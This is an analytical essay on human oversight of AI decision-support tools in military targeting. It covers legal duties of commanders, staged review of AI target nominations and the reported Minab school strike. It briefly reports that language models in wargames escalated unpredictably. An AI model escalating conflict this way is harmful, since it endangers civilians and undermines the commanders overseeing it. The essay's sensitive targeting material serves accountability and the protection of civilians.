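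An untrained analyst may misread a confidence score, and general education about AI helps only a little. The White House ordered a national-security AI curriculum, due by 3 October, on the capabilities and limits of current systems, but the analyst needs to know that this detector confuses fuel trucks with water trucks. A unit that doesn't know the conditions in which the detector was tested may rely on its daylight error rate at dusk.

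Fallback to manual work is easy to neglect because practising it takes staff time on days when the tool works. Suppose three analysts can follow twelve video feeds with the detector but only three without it. If the detector fails during an operation, nobody watches the other nine feeds, and staff may have been using one of them to check a road for civilians. The commander should decide beforehand which feeds to keep and which attacks to postpone, because attacking at the same pace would mean relying on a quarter of the former coverage. Liang reports that the Senate committee's June text would require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, but those only help people who have practised working manually.

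An analyst who lacks the authority to suspend a faulty tool can reject its bad detections and still have to leave it running for the next shift. The American and NATO principles do not specify who may switch a system off, but Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill would give the accountable decision-maker both the authority and the practical ability to pause its use.

NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system on which forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction on modifications would also protect an authorisation based on one version of a model. Neither restriction gives a commander a reason to keep a faulty tool running. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action.

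Most of these entries belong in an order, which a commander can change quickly. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, sees a role for doctrine in setting limits that should bind every service, such as a ban on delegating certain functions to AI.

### Who is available to check

Authorisation depends on having staff to produce and read test results. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. As of February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts for that work. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.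 Officials told the auditors that meetings had lapsed because of other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. GAO recommended that the department address the staffing needs and give the council a formal charter.

These figures cover only one central office. The armed services also employ testers, so the figures don't show that any particular targeting tool went untested. But Maven is spreading so quickly that a commander would be unwise to assume anyone in Washington has checked how their headquarters uses it.

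The Pentagon's independent operational test office has also lost staff. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, starting in May 2025, and that staffing later partly recovered. The June Senate text would require the office to confirm that AI systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

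*Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region. Testers would then work near the officers who sign authorisations. A command without testers can still limit which uses it authorises. For example, it could allow vehicle detection, which an analyst can check by eye, and refuse predictions that nobody on the staff can evaluate.

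### A recommendation gives no authority to attack

Authority to attack passes from person to person. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", so a program cannot be part of it. A program's target nomination has the same standing as an intelligence report. It may give an officer a reason to attack, but the officer's authority to do so must come from a superior's delegation and the rules of engagement.

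Those rules can limit an officer's power by target, area, time and expected civilian harm. Suppose a battalion commander may approve attacks in which staff expect no civilian deaths, a brigade commander may approve up to three, and anything higher goes to the division. Software recommends attacking a fuel convoy within ten minutes and estimates four deaths. Neither the battalion nor the brigade commander can approve the attack, even if waiting for the division means the convoy escapes. Orders can also forbid a recommended attack that the law would allow. If the government has suspended attacks on fuel supplies during ceasefire talks, nobody in the division may attack the convoy, even though it may still be a lawful target.

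AI outputs cause more trouble when an officer's authority depends on the facts they supply. If an update to the casualty model lowers the estimate for the convoy from four to three, the decision passes from the division to the brigade, even though nobody has delegated it. One remedy is to base the level of approval on the upper end of the plausible range. An estimate of two deaths with a range from zero to five would then still go to the division. It also makes sense to have a low estimate checked by someone other than the officer who would gain authority from it.

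A commander under pressure might order staff to attack everything a model scores above 0.9. Standing permissions are common in war, such as permission to fire on any enemy artillery in a given valley, but troops must still verify that the target is enemy artillery. A permission based on a score is different because anyone who retrains the model or adjusts its settings changes whom the unit attacks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI agents the rule that a delegate cannot delegate further without authority. The rule is an equally good objection to an officer letting a score decide whether to strike.

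Blycha and colleagues propose turning rules of engagement and mission plans into clauses that software checks before a system acts. Authority would narrow with each delegation, and the software would block an engagement outside the rules or refer it to an identified commander. This could plausibly work for limits on area, time and type of target. In decision support, a similar check could stop the nomination of a target inside a no-strike zone from reaching the battalion. It would not determine whether four deaths are excessive. The proposal has not yet been validated empirically.

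Officers who write delegations also need current definitions. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April that allows more use of AI in designating targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) describes a revision of the service's targeting publication that includes 50 revised definitions, recent changes to dynamic targeting and new requirements on civilian harm. A delegation that uses the old definitions could give an officer more authority than the commander intended.

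### Command responsibility and individual guilt

Article 87 of Protocol I requires commanders to make sure their forces know their legal obligations, to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Article 86 makes superiors personally answerable under criminal or disciplinary law for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it.

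Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a similar test for military commanders. The forces must have been under the commander's effective control and have committed crimes because the commander did not control them properly. The commander must have known of the crimes, or "should have known" in the circumstances, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or to refer them for investigation. Britain and Australia are parties to the Statute, but the United States and Israel are not.

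In a targeting cell, the warning signs that should alert a commander might include a log of one analyst accepting 400 nominations in an hour, or three reports in a week that the tool labels clinics as barracks. A commander who reads these and changes nothing will find it very hard to avoid responsibility if unlawful attacks follow. A commander who arranges not to receive them has little protection where the test is what the commander should have known.

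Both articles depend on wrongdoing by a human subordinate. Under Article 28 that wrongdoing must be a crime, so a commander is not guilty merely because software made a mistake. Such a crime is hard to prove because Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a civilian's death, a person must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read that phrase to require virtual certainty, so knowing that it might occur is not enough.

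Suppose an analyst accepts the label "barracks" for an apartment block and sincerely believes it. The analyst has not intentionally directed an attack at civilians, because the analyst did not know they were there. The commander who neglected the analyst's training is not guilty under Article 28 either, since there was no crime to prevent. If the analyst knew that only families lived there and passed the file on anyway, both could be guilty.

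Suppose each of the 80 nominations that the officer in the earlier example approves has a 94% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 80 are correct is 0.94 to the power of 80, or about 0.7%, so the officer can be practically certain that at least one attack will hit the wrong target. A prosecutor could call this awareness that civilian deaths will occur in the ordinary course of events. A court would more likely look at each attack separately, and in each one the officer had good reason to expect a lawful target. The prosecutor's argument would also make criminals of the commanders in almost any long air campaign, since they know that some strikes will be mistaken.

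That defence fails if the nominations come straight from the tool and only 48% are correct. The officer then knows that each target is more likely to be wrong than right. Yet a 52% chance of error is far from virtual certainty, so Article 30 might not cover conduct that Article 57 plainly forbids. But Protocol I's list of grave breaches uses "wilfully", which the ICRC's commentary takes to include recklessness, so a national court that applied this standard might convict the officer.

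### The argument that nobody is responsible

Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) examines who would be accountable for an attack on a hospital that an AI system had misidentified as a command centre. The commander accepted a recommendation presented as nearly certain while under severe time pressure. The analyst had no access to the data behind it. The programmer wrote the code months or years earlier and knew nothing about the hospital. None of them meant to attack a hospital, and no court can punish software. The article concludes that existing law leaves a gap in accountability.

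The article also argues that the law puts the whole burden on the last operator, who had neither the time nor the information to challenge the machine's output. This is compatible with its other complaint, though the two seem opposed, because the most junior person involved may lose a career even if no one committed a crime.

The main reply is that several people had duties before the strike. Somebody authorised the tool without testing it on hospitals, somebody set a pace that left the analyst no time, and somebody decided that analysts could do without the source data. Article 57 of Protocol I already required the planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, and Article 87 required their commander to prepare and supervise them. Under the Australian Department of Defence's approach to AI, officials likewise remain accountable for what they contributed at any stage of a system's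 life. Article 91 also makes the state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and the state may owe compensation for a violation even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

An American commander's responsibility for a strike comes from the law of armed conflict and military law. NSPM-11's clause on commanders' accountability concerns censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the memorandum more broadly, as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command.

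The reply explains responsibility better than it justifies punishment. Authorising a tool carelessly may justify dismissal but is seldom a war crime, and if six people each made a small mistake, perhaps none of them deserves a severe penalty. Honest mistakes created this gap between responsibility and punishment long before AI, because an officer who sincerely trusted a bad informant was not a war criminal. AI could widen the gap by producing more honest mistakes and giving more people a respectable excuse for not checking.

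Whether anyone is held accountable for the earlier failures also depends on records. Blycha and colleagues describe the risk that an inquiry cannot establish who authorised an attack, under which orders and on what data. The authorisation and the decision log should supply most of this information.

Small Wars Journal proposes three tests for the operator, who should be able to explain why the tool recommends a target, have time for a real legal assessment, and be free to reject even a high-scoring recommendation. These are good tests, but an operator can hardly pass them alone, because the commander decides how much training operators get, how many recommendations they receive, and what happens to someone who rejects one.

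### Ninety seconds with an ally's tool

The article in The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a recommendation at 2.47 a.m. from a partner country's model to strike one of seven targets on a dynamic list. The confidence score is 0.94. The partner's intelligence cell, whose members the commander has never met, has studied the target's pattern of life for sixteen hours. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the Australian legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice. No written procedure covers the situation. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, puts one question to the partner's intelligence staff and authorises the strike. The strike goes as planned, and the commander thinks about it for six months.

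The Australian standard applies to the commander's decision because Australia is responsible for the conduct of its own forces, and its officers must follow Protocol I and Australian rules of engagement whoever built the tool. If the partner's aircraft will carry out the attack, the strike must also satisfy the partner's rules, because the crew must obey them. The stricter limit then applies. If the partner allows up to four expected civilian deaths and Australia allows two, the commander cannot authorise a strike expected to kill three civilians. The Cove reports that in practice Australian commanders work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool, but even if that is accurate, it doesn't change their legal duties.

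In thirty seconds, a well-prepared lawyer could say whether the target falls within Australian rules of engagement, but nobody could audit the file. To review sixteen hours of the partner's work in ninety seconds, the commander would have to cover more than ten minutes of it every second. Much of the review could have happened earlier, though, because the coalition headquarters had been working on the list since the previous shift. If that shift lasted eight hours, one Australian analyst could have spent over an hour on each of the seven files.

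Before the deployment, the two countries should also have agreed on what information the partner will share. Australia needs to know what the model's labels mean, how the model performed in tests under local conditions, and what a score of 0.94 means in those conditions. The partner should give notice when the model changes and identify the kinds of evidence behind each nomination. Export controls may prevent it from sharing technical data, a risk that Blycha and colleagues list for coalition operations. In that case, Australia could authorise the tool for fewer tasks, such as suggesting where Australian sensors should look.

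The agreement should record each country's caveats (national limits on what its forces may do) and name the officer who can refuse on that country's behalf. Coalitions often call this officer the red-card holder. Australia would also have to choose an Accountable Officer for the borrowed tool. The Australian Department of Defence gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples of the role, but Australia may have none of these for software it did not buy.

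If the countries have agreed none of this, the commander should treat the recommendation as a tip from a source of unknown reliability, which may still be enough if other evidence confirms it. If live video shows a crew loading a rocket launcher aimed at coalition troops, the commander can verify the target without the model and has a strong reason to act quickly. The commander should let the ninety seconds expire without acting on the recommendation if the case rests on sixteen hours of movements that no Australian has examined.

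The partner might then carry out the strike under its own authority. In that case the refusal would not have saved anyone, but Australia would not have decided on an attack its commander could not justify. Refusing is also easier when the agreement treats refusal as a normal outcome, because a commander who has to work out at 2.47 a.m. whether refusal is allowed will be tempted to approve the strike.

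## Human review at each stage of an operation

The Australian commander with ninety seconds to decide depended on work others had done hours or years earlier. Published rules on military AI mostly cover the moment of approval and give little detail about that earlier work. In March 2026, Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth whether any AI used in the war with Iran was subject to human review "and at what point", Common Dreams reported. A useful answer would name several points, because an imagery analyst can catch errors that a commander has no chance to see.

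Suppose enemy drones keep hitting a division's supply road, and software nominates a two-storey building in a river town as the workshop that assembles them. The division's country has ratified Protocol I and follows NATO's targeting procedures. The real practices cited in this example are mostly American, because reporters have learned more about those.

### Detection and intelligence

A vision model compares satellite images of the town and marks a building where vans have started to park at night. Another program connects the address with two intercepted calls about motors and labels the building "drone workshop", with a score of 0.91. An imagery analyst reviews the detection and a linguist reviews the calls. The analyst needs the images, their dates and an older image for comparison, while the linguist needs the recordings as well as the machine translation. Either can reject the label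 and keep the observation, for example by changing "drone workshop" to "building with night deliveries". The record should keep the rejected label next to the correction so that the force can count the tool's mistakes.

The analyst should not treat the confidence score of 0.91 as evidence in itself. In 2021, according to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Newer systems may be far more accurate, but only results under local conditions can show that.

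Old data can mislead even a very good AI model. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that planners choose which datasets an AI targeting platform uses, and that such platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. Someone should therefore review the choice of datasets and the settings for flagging old data before anyone relies on an output. The New York Times (2026) reported that the US military expects intelligence officers to use recent imagery to update old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports a former DIA analyst's claim that internal rules also require staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that many files went unreviewed for longer.

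The existing file on the river town lists a warehouse as vacant, based on a four-year-old survey. A photograph from last week shows a dozen bicycles by the side door.

### Vetting and validation

A targeting analyst now uses software to draft a file on how the workshop supports the drone attacks. Reviewers then vet the file by checking whether the intelligence is accurate. In validation, the board described earlier decides whether the target is lawful and worth attacking. If vetting is skipped, the board can validate the wrong building, even when the file is well written.

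Vetting is optional under current US doctrine, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether US Central Command vetted targets before attacking Iran. A commander can require every AI-nominated target in their command to pass vetting.

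The vetting reviewer should come from outside the team that built the file. The reviewer needs every original source with its date, and any doubts recorded about the address in any database. The reviewer can correct the file, return it for more work, or remove the target from the list.

Here the reviewer asks about the bicycles, and a search of local notices shows that electronics classes are held on the upper floor from six to nine on weekday evenings. Separate drone video shows enemy soldiers collecting finished drones from the ground floor. The building can still be a military objective because the enemy uses it, but the file now lists about 14 students upstairs five evenings a week.

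A validated file can also become outdated. A former senior defense official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once a building is in the database, it may go unreviewed until someone again considers a strike. An expiry date on each file would prompt another review, or at least stop the file from reaching a strike list unnoticed.

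### Civilian harm and the choice of weapon

Software can search for civilians near the workshop and estimate how many an attack would kill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir program that searches a circle around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and homes. The program always searches the global no-strike list. Users choose the other lists, the size of the circle and how many times to run the check.

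Those choices can determine whether a civilian site appears in the results. If the division sets a radius of 250 metres, a clinic 260 metres away does not appear, and the empty result looks like evidence that there is no clinic. The collateral-damage specialist therefore needs to see the radius, the lists and the date of each list. Palantir also offers AI that looks for civilians in less structured sources, such as news reports and social media, and lets users confirm or reject each detection. The specialist should need stronger grounds to reject a detection than to confirm one, because wrongly rejecting one can lead to civilian deaths.

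The software estimates that an attack would kill 15 civilians during the evening class and one, a night watchman, at 3 a.m. The legal adviser can reject the label "within limits", ask for a better estimate or advise against attacking in the evening. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that relying too heavily on computational models risks displacing the contextual judgement that proportionality requires. One simple protection is for the commander to record in a sentence why the expected harm is not excessive for this attack, because the estimate does not contain that reasoning.

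Human review also requires staff. Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by 90%. Those teams had helped with target planning, no-strike lists and the choice of weapons.

Maven suggested attack routes and munitions for strikes in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. For the workshop, similar software ranks a large bomb first because an aircraft carrying one is 40 minutes away. A weapons specialist reviews the ranking and needs to see the expected civilian harm for every option, including those the software discarded. The specialist finds that a smaller bomb at 3 a.m. would also destroy the ground floor, and rejects the top-ranked option. The record should give the reason, so that nobody on the next shift mistakes the change for an error and restores the faster plan.

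### Approval and the last look

The officer with engagement authority receives a summary of all this, partly drafted by software, and needs to know who checked what, what doubts remain and which conditions the reviewers attached. The Cove proposes a spoken routine in which the operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag on where the data came from, and the commander acknowledges each one by name. A second authority would also have to agree to strikes above a set threshold of civilian harm.

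The routine would stop a commander from approving a partner's output without noticing whose it is. But the four items describe the tool and its data, and do not include any reason the target might be wrong. A useful fifth item would be the best reason for doubt, which for the workshop would be the students. The officer approves an attack between 2 and 4 a.m. on condition that nobody is upstairs, and the order to the aircrew must repeat that condition.

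Someone then has to look at the target again. For American targets planned in advance, human reviewers look over the list 24 to 48 hours before the strike, former military leaders told Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If reviewers notice an anomaly, they commonly ask for computer vision to compare old and new images. But reviewers who see only the current image may have no reason to suspect a change, so it would be better to run the comparison on every target and have a person examine whatever it finds.

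On the first night, drone video shows lights on the upper floor, and the crew suspends the attack. Both the law and the order require this. Crews can also hold back when nothing requires them to. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about escorting an Army convoy that came under fire from buildings in a town in Afghanistan in 2010. The rules allowed Cantwell and another F-16 pilot to bomb the buildings, but they decided not to because they feared for civilians nearby. A gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. A cruise missile has no pilot to make that choice, so the last human check usually has to come before launch.

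### Assessing the strike

The next night the building is dark, and the bomb hits the ground floor. A model compares images from before and after the strike and labels the target "destroyed". An analyst who did not help nominate the building should review that result along with local reports of casualties. The analyst can reject the label or reopen the question of what the building was.

A model that assesses damage only by comparing roofs would count a precise hit on a school as a success. US damage assessment has a third stage that can address this problem, as Cohen describes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The earlier stages cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant intelligence to determine what happened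 and how it affected the mission. By early July, nobody had ordered that stage for the February strike on the school in Minab. A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation was meant to replace it, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have happened at the same time.

For the workshop, the analyst records that the watchman died and that the blast broke the clinic's windows, which the estimate had not predicted. Those facts should go back to the people who maintain the target database and the casualty model.

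### Which of these checks are binding

In the table below, "law" means the duties in Protocol I. "Binding policy" means orders and a force's mandatory procedures, which vary by country and operation. The last column lists good practice that a commander can make binding with an order.

| Stage | Law | Binding policy | Recommended practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and intelligence | Take constant care to spare civilians | Deadlines for revalidating old files, where a force sets them | Show the age of the data; keep rejected labels |
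| Development and vetting | Verify the target as far as feasible | Validation before listing, where orders require it | Compulsory vetting by an outsider; expiry dates |
| Legal and collateral-damage review | Take precautions; refrain from disproportionate attacks; make legal advisers available | No-strike rules and casualty thresholds | Show the search radius and the date of each list |
| Choice of weapon | Choose feasible means that avoid or minimise civilian harm | Weapon limits in the rules of engagement | Show civilian harm beside speed; keep discarded options |
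| Approval | Decide in good faith, as a reasonable commander would | Approval by the officer with engagement authority | Spoken routine; second authority above a harm threshold |
| Last check | Cancel or suspend if the target is not military or the harm would be disproportionate | Conditions in the attack order | Compare old and new images of every target |
| Assessment | Report and repress breaches | The force's damage-assessment procedure | After-action record that names the model |

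The law applies throughout an operation, but it does not specify who must examine which image, and policies on military AI rarely do. Assaad and Dorsey call for transparency, auditability and human control at target development, validation, engagement and assessment. Those are the right stages, but each headquarters would still have to turn these principles into procedures.

### When the target is moving

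Suppose instead that an analyst sees soldiers load long crates into a white van, which drives away. The division has about 20 minutes before the van reaches a tunnel. Approval to attack the workshop does not cover the van, because the van is a different target with different civilians nearby.

Staff can shorten the paperwork by having the legal adviser give an opinion aloud instead of in writing, and having the analyst describe the evidence instead of building a full file. The Cove's spoken routine has a version for urgent targets, in which the commander signs a checklist of the same four items.

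Other work has to be done before the shift starts. Engineers should test the detector on local vans, and staff should load current no-strike data for the road. Lawyers and commanders should agree on what would identify a van as military and how many expected deaths would require a decision by a higher headquarters. Planners can also have a small weapon ready nearby so that the crew does not have to use a large one.

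A few checks are required however short the time. Suppose a crew is preparing to attack a van before it reaches a tunnel. Somebody must verify, as far as feasible, that the van is a military objective and consider the people around it. An officer with the necessary authority must approve the attack, and the crew must be able to stop it. If the software loses the van behind a market for 40 seconds and then labels a vehicle "same vehicle, 0.93", an analyst has to identify it again. If nobody can do so before the tunnel, the crew cannot attack, even though the van will escape.

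Developers want AI to help with this kind of work. In June 2025, an Air Force squadron in Nevada tested a tool that gives real-time recommendations to dynamic targeting teams. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such speed is in tension with a thorough look at who lives nearby. The tension eases if the software saves staff time on tasks such as finding an available aircraft and they spend that time examining the street around the van.

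### A matrix of phase, tempo and AI role

The Cove proposes that Australia publish a matrix of standards for such cases. One axis is the targeting phase: intelligence and surveillance, target development, target acquisition, engagement, or assessment of effects. Another is tempo, which can be deliberate, dynamic or time-sensitive. The last is the role of the AI, which can be decision support, recommendation, or recommendation with execution. That makes 5 × 3 × 3, or 45 cells, and the article leaves all of them empty. Three could read as follows:

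| Cell | Example | Who reviews | What they must see | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target development, deliberate, recommendation | Software nominates the workshop | An analyst from outside the team, then the validation board | Original sources, their dates and every recorded doubt | A doubt is unresolved |
| Target acquisition, dynamic, decision support | Software tracks the van | A video analyst | Live video and the time of any break in tracking | Tracking broke and nobody has identified the van again |
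| Engagement, time-sensitive, recommendation with execution | Software proposes a strike on a rocket launcher and sends the approved order to an aircraft | The officer with engagement authority, then the crew | A live view of the launcher and its surroundings | There is no live view, or the crew cannot abort |

In the last cell, the software transmits the order only after the officer approves it. If the software could act without approval, the system would be an autonomous weapon and different rules would apply.

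Some cells should be marked "not permitted" rather than left blank, since a blank cell does not forbid the combination. For example, combining target development with execution is hard to justify because nobody has validated the target yet.

The matrix also has no axis for harm, so a remote radar and an apartment block can fall in the same cell. Adding three levels of harm would produce 135 cells, too many for a duty officer to remember. A simpler solution is to keep the 45 cells and require a second authority to review any decision above a single harm threshold, whichever cell it falls in.

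### Summaries, plans and supply forecasts

Most AI outputs in a headquarters are not used to build target lists. CSET argues that decision-support tools can help with nearly any recurring decision that involves large amounts of varied data. The Pentagon plans to put models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft on its classified networks to combine data and support decisions, according to a July letter on AI contracts (U.S. Senate, 2026).

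If a language model condenses 40 reports on the river town into one page, an intelligence analyst should trace every important claim to the original report. The analyst should separately check for omissions, for example by opening a few reports that the summary does not cite and searching all 40 for words such as "school" and "clinic". If the search turns up the evening classes, the analyst adds them to the summary and records the change.

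The people who would have to carry out a proposed course of action should review it. If software recommends crossing the river at the northern bridge, an engineer can check whether the bridge will hold a tank, and a supply officer can check whether fuel will arrive in time. They need to see the assumptions and the rejected options, and they must be free to reject the whole plan, not just edit it. Solomon's *Regulating LLMs in Warfare* proposes that an officer ranked lieutenant colonel or higher, or a civilian equivalent, approve language-model outputs for strategic or crisis planning before anyone uses them. One reason is that every major language model tested in wargames described in a Stanford policy brief escalated unpredictably. Senior approval makes sense for a plan that could widen a war, but it would add little to a decision such as which bridge to cross.

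A reviewer of a supply forecast mostly needs to check its range. Suppose a model predicts that a field hospital will need 60 units of blood over three days, with a plausible range of 40 to 110. Patients may die if the hospital orders 60 units and needs 100, while some blood may go to waste if it orders 110 and needs 60. A medical supply officer can protect patients by ordering near the top of the range, and may not need to examine the model that day. The officer should still record the forecast and the actual use, because a model that always forecasts too low needs correcting.

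### Matching review to the harm an error could do

A headquarters cannot examine every AI output closely. Suppose its reviewers have 600 minutes a day for 190 routine summaries and 10 target nominations. If they divide the time equally, every output gets three minutes. If they spend one minute on each summary, they have 410 minutes left, or 41 for each nomination, which gives them time to open the sources behind a strike.

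Reviewers should consider both how severe an error would be and whether someone could correct it before it does harm. A wrong estimate of next month's fuel use is serious, but the supply staff will see actual consumption every day and can correct the estimate. There may be no later check to catch a wrong target.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, doubts that collateral-damage tools would suit a war with China, where forces might attack thousands of targets a day. His examples include an invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait. He has a point about the search for nearby houses, which is unnecessary for a ship at sea. Reviewers could skip that step to save time, but they would still have to make sure that the ship is not a ferry.

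Setting the level of review by type of document goes wrong when someone uses the document for a new purpose. Suppose an analyst spends a minute checking the one-page summary for a morning briefing. The summary says that the building "is used for drone assembly", which was one source's guess. Two weeks later, a targeting analyst copies the phrase into the workshop's file, where it looks like a finding. The original check was adequate for a briefing at which nobody could order an attack, but it is far too light for evidence supporting a strike.

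The summary may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose staff begin with an even chance that the building is a workshop. An intercept that is four times as likely to exist if the building is a workshop as if it isn't raises the probability to 80%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to 94%. But if the second report only summarizes the same intercept, the probability is still 80%, even though the file lists two sources.

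The level of review should therefore depend on how a summary is used. Each summary can include a note such as "checked for briefing only", with links to its sources. Anyone who wants to put a claim from it in a target file would then have to check those sources and get the claim reviewed to the standard for a strike. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such summaries, so for now the rule would have to come from a commander's order.

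### When each reviewer trusts the last one

Staff have to divide the work, because a commander who repeated every analyst's check would have time to approve almost nothing. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how the US military spent decades refining its human processes for gathering intelligence, studying targets and assessing damage, and presents them as the basis for using AI throughout targeting. Dividing the work depends on everyone knowing what the others have checked, and it fails when people treat a file's progress through the system as proof that somebody has examined it.

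Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and a reviewer who opens the sources catches 80% of the errors that reach them. If three people review independently, 20 errors remain after the first review, four after the second and about one after the third. If the second and third reviewers only confirm that the first has signed, all 20 remain. Each file carries three signatures in both cases, so the files look the same.

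The strike on the Minab school, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children, seems to have followed this pattern. The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to The New York Times, a fence separated the school from the base by 2016, and satellite images show public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. The DIA's data still labelled the building a military target, and officers at Central Command used those data to set the coordinates.

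Several people had the chance to stop the error. One analyst raised concerns in 2019 but entered them in a tool that was not connected to the authoritative target database, according to press reports cited in a July letter from the U.S. Senate (2026). Later reviews did not correct the database. Senator Tim Kaine's letter to Hegseth (Kaine, 2026) adds that staff kept revalidating the school as a lawful target. The target-development platform displayed warnings, which commanders reportedly ignored for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If these reports are right, that conclusion is hard to dispute, since recent images existed and the platform had indicated that another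 check was needed.

AI's role in the error is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Albergotti's sources blamed people. But in September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with old imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. Woodcock and Dorsey offer an explanation that fits both accounts: AI may not have created the bad data, but it helped turn them into a strike faster and left fewer opportunities to check them. Nobody outside the Pentagon can test this explanation until it publishes the review.

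The same thing happened without modern AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

It would help if each signer recorded a specific check, such as "I compared this building with an image from 3 May and found a new entrance". More signatures would not have helped in either case. A recorded doubt should also block the target in every linked system until a named person resolves it in writing. Kaine asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns and what happens to the target afterwards. Any headquarters should answer these questions before a war. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with public services such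 as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to examine.

### The record of a decision

After the Minab strike, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked what the intended target had been, what led to the error, who had authorised the strike and which weapons and systems forces had used. A decent record should answer such questions within hours. For the workshop, it could look like this:

| Item | Sample entry | What it lets an investigator find out |
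|---|---|---|
| Model version | Detector 4.2, flags at 0.85 or above | Which other targets came from the same version and setting |
| Inputs | Two dated satellite images, two intercepts, a four-year-old survey | What the model and the reviewers could have known |
| Confidence | "Drone workshop" 0.91, "warehouse" 0.06 | Whether the screen showed any doubt |
| Reviewers | Name, role, time and documents opened at each stage | Who checked what, and who only signed |
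| Changes | Classes added to file; smaller bomb; attack moved to 3 a.m. | Where people departed from the output |
| Reasons | Students upstairs in the evening; smaller bomb sufficient | Whether the decision was reasonable at the time |

Solomon proposes that the force log the prompt, the output and a brief justification, and keep the log for at least five years. That would be enough for a language model that answers from the prompt alone. If the model also searches a database, the log has to include the documents it retrieved, because they may change later. The Cove's after-action record would add the evidence staff used for verification and would go to a higher formation, where officers could spot an error that several units share.

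Protocol I does not require a log of AI outputs, but a commander will find it hard to report and repress breaches without one. Until Congress enacts a duty like the one in the June Senate bill, a commander can order staff to keep a log. It should include rejected target nominations as well as strikes, to show how often reviewers said no.

The software should fill in as much of the record as possible while people work, because an officer who writes down reasons after a bad strike will tend to remember the ones that justify it. An automatic log can show that an analyst had an image open for two minutes, but not whether the analyst was thinking about it.

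The people still using the tool also need access to what investigators learn. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews about Minab, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. A force may have good reason to protect witness statements during an inquiry, but it can still tell other units the same day which model version, database and image dates were involved, so that they can check their own target lists before the next attack.

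## Evidence on whether human review catches errors

Human review protects civilians only if reviewers notice when an AI output is wrong. Researchers have rarely tested whether military users notice these errors. Public information about recent wars includes many figures on how fast forces attacked, but very little on how many targets nominated by AI were rejected by reviewers.

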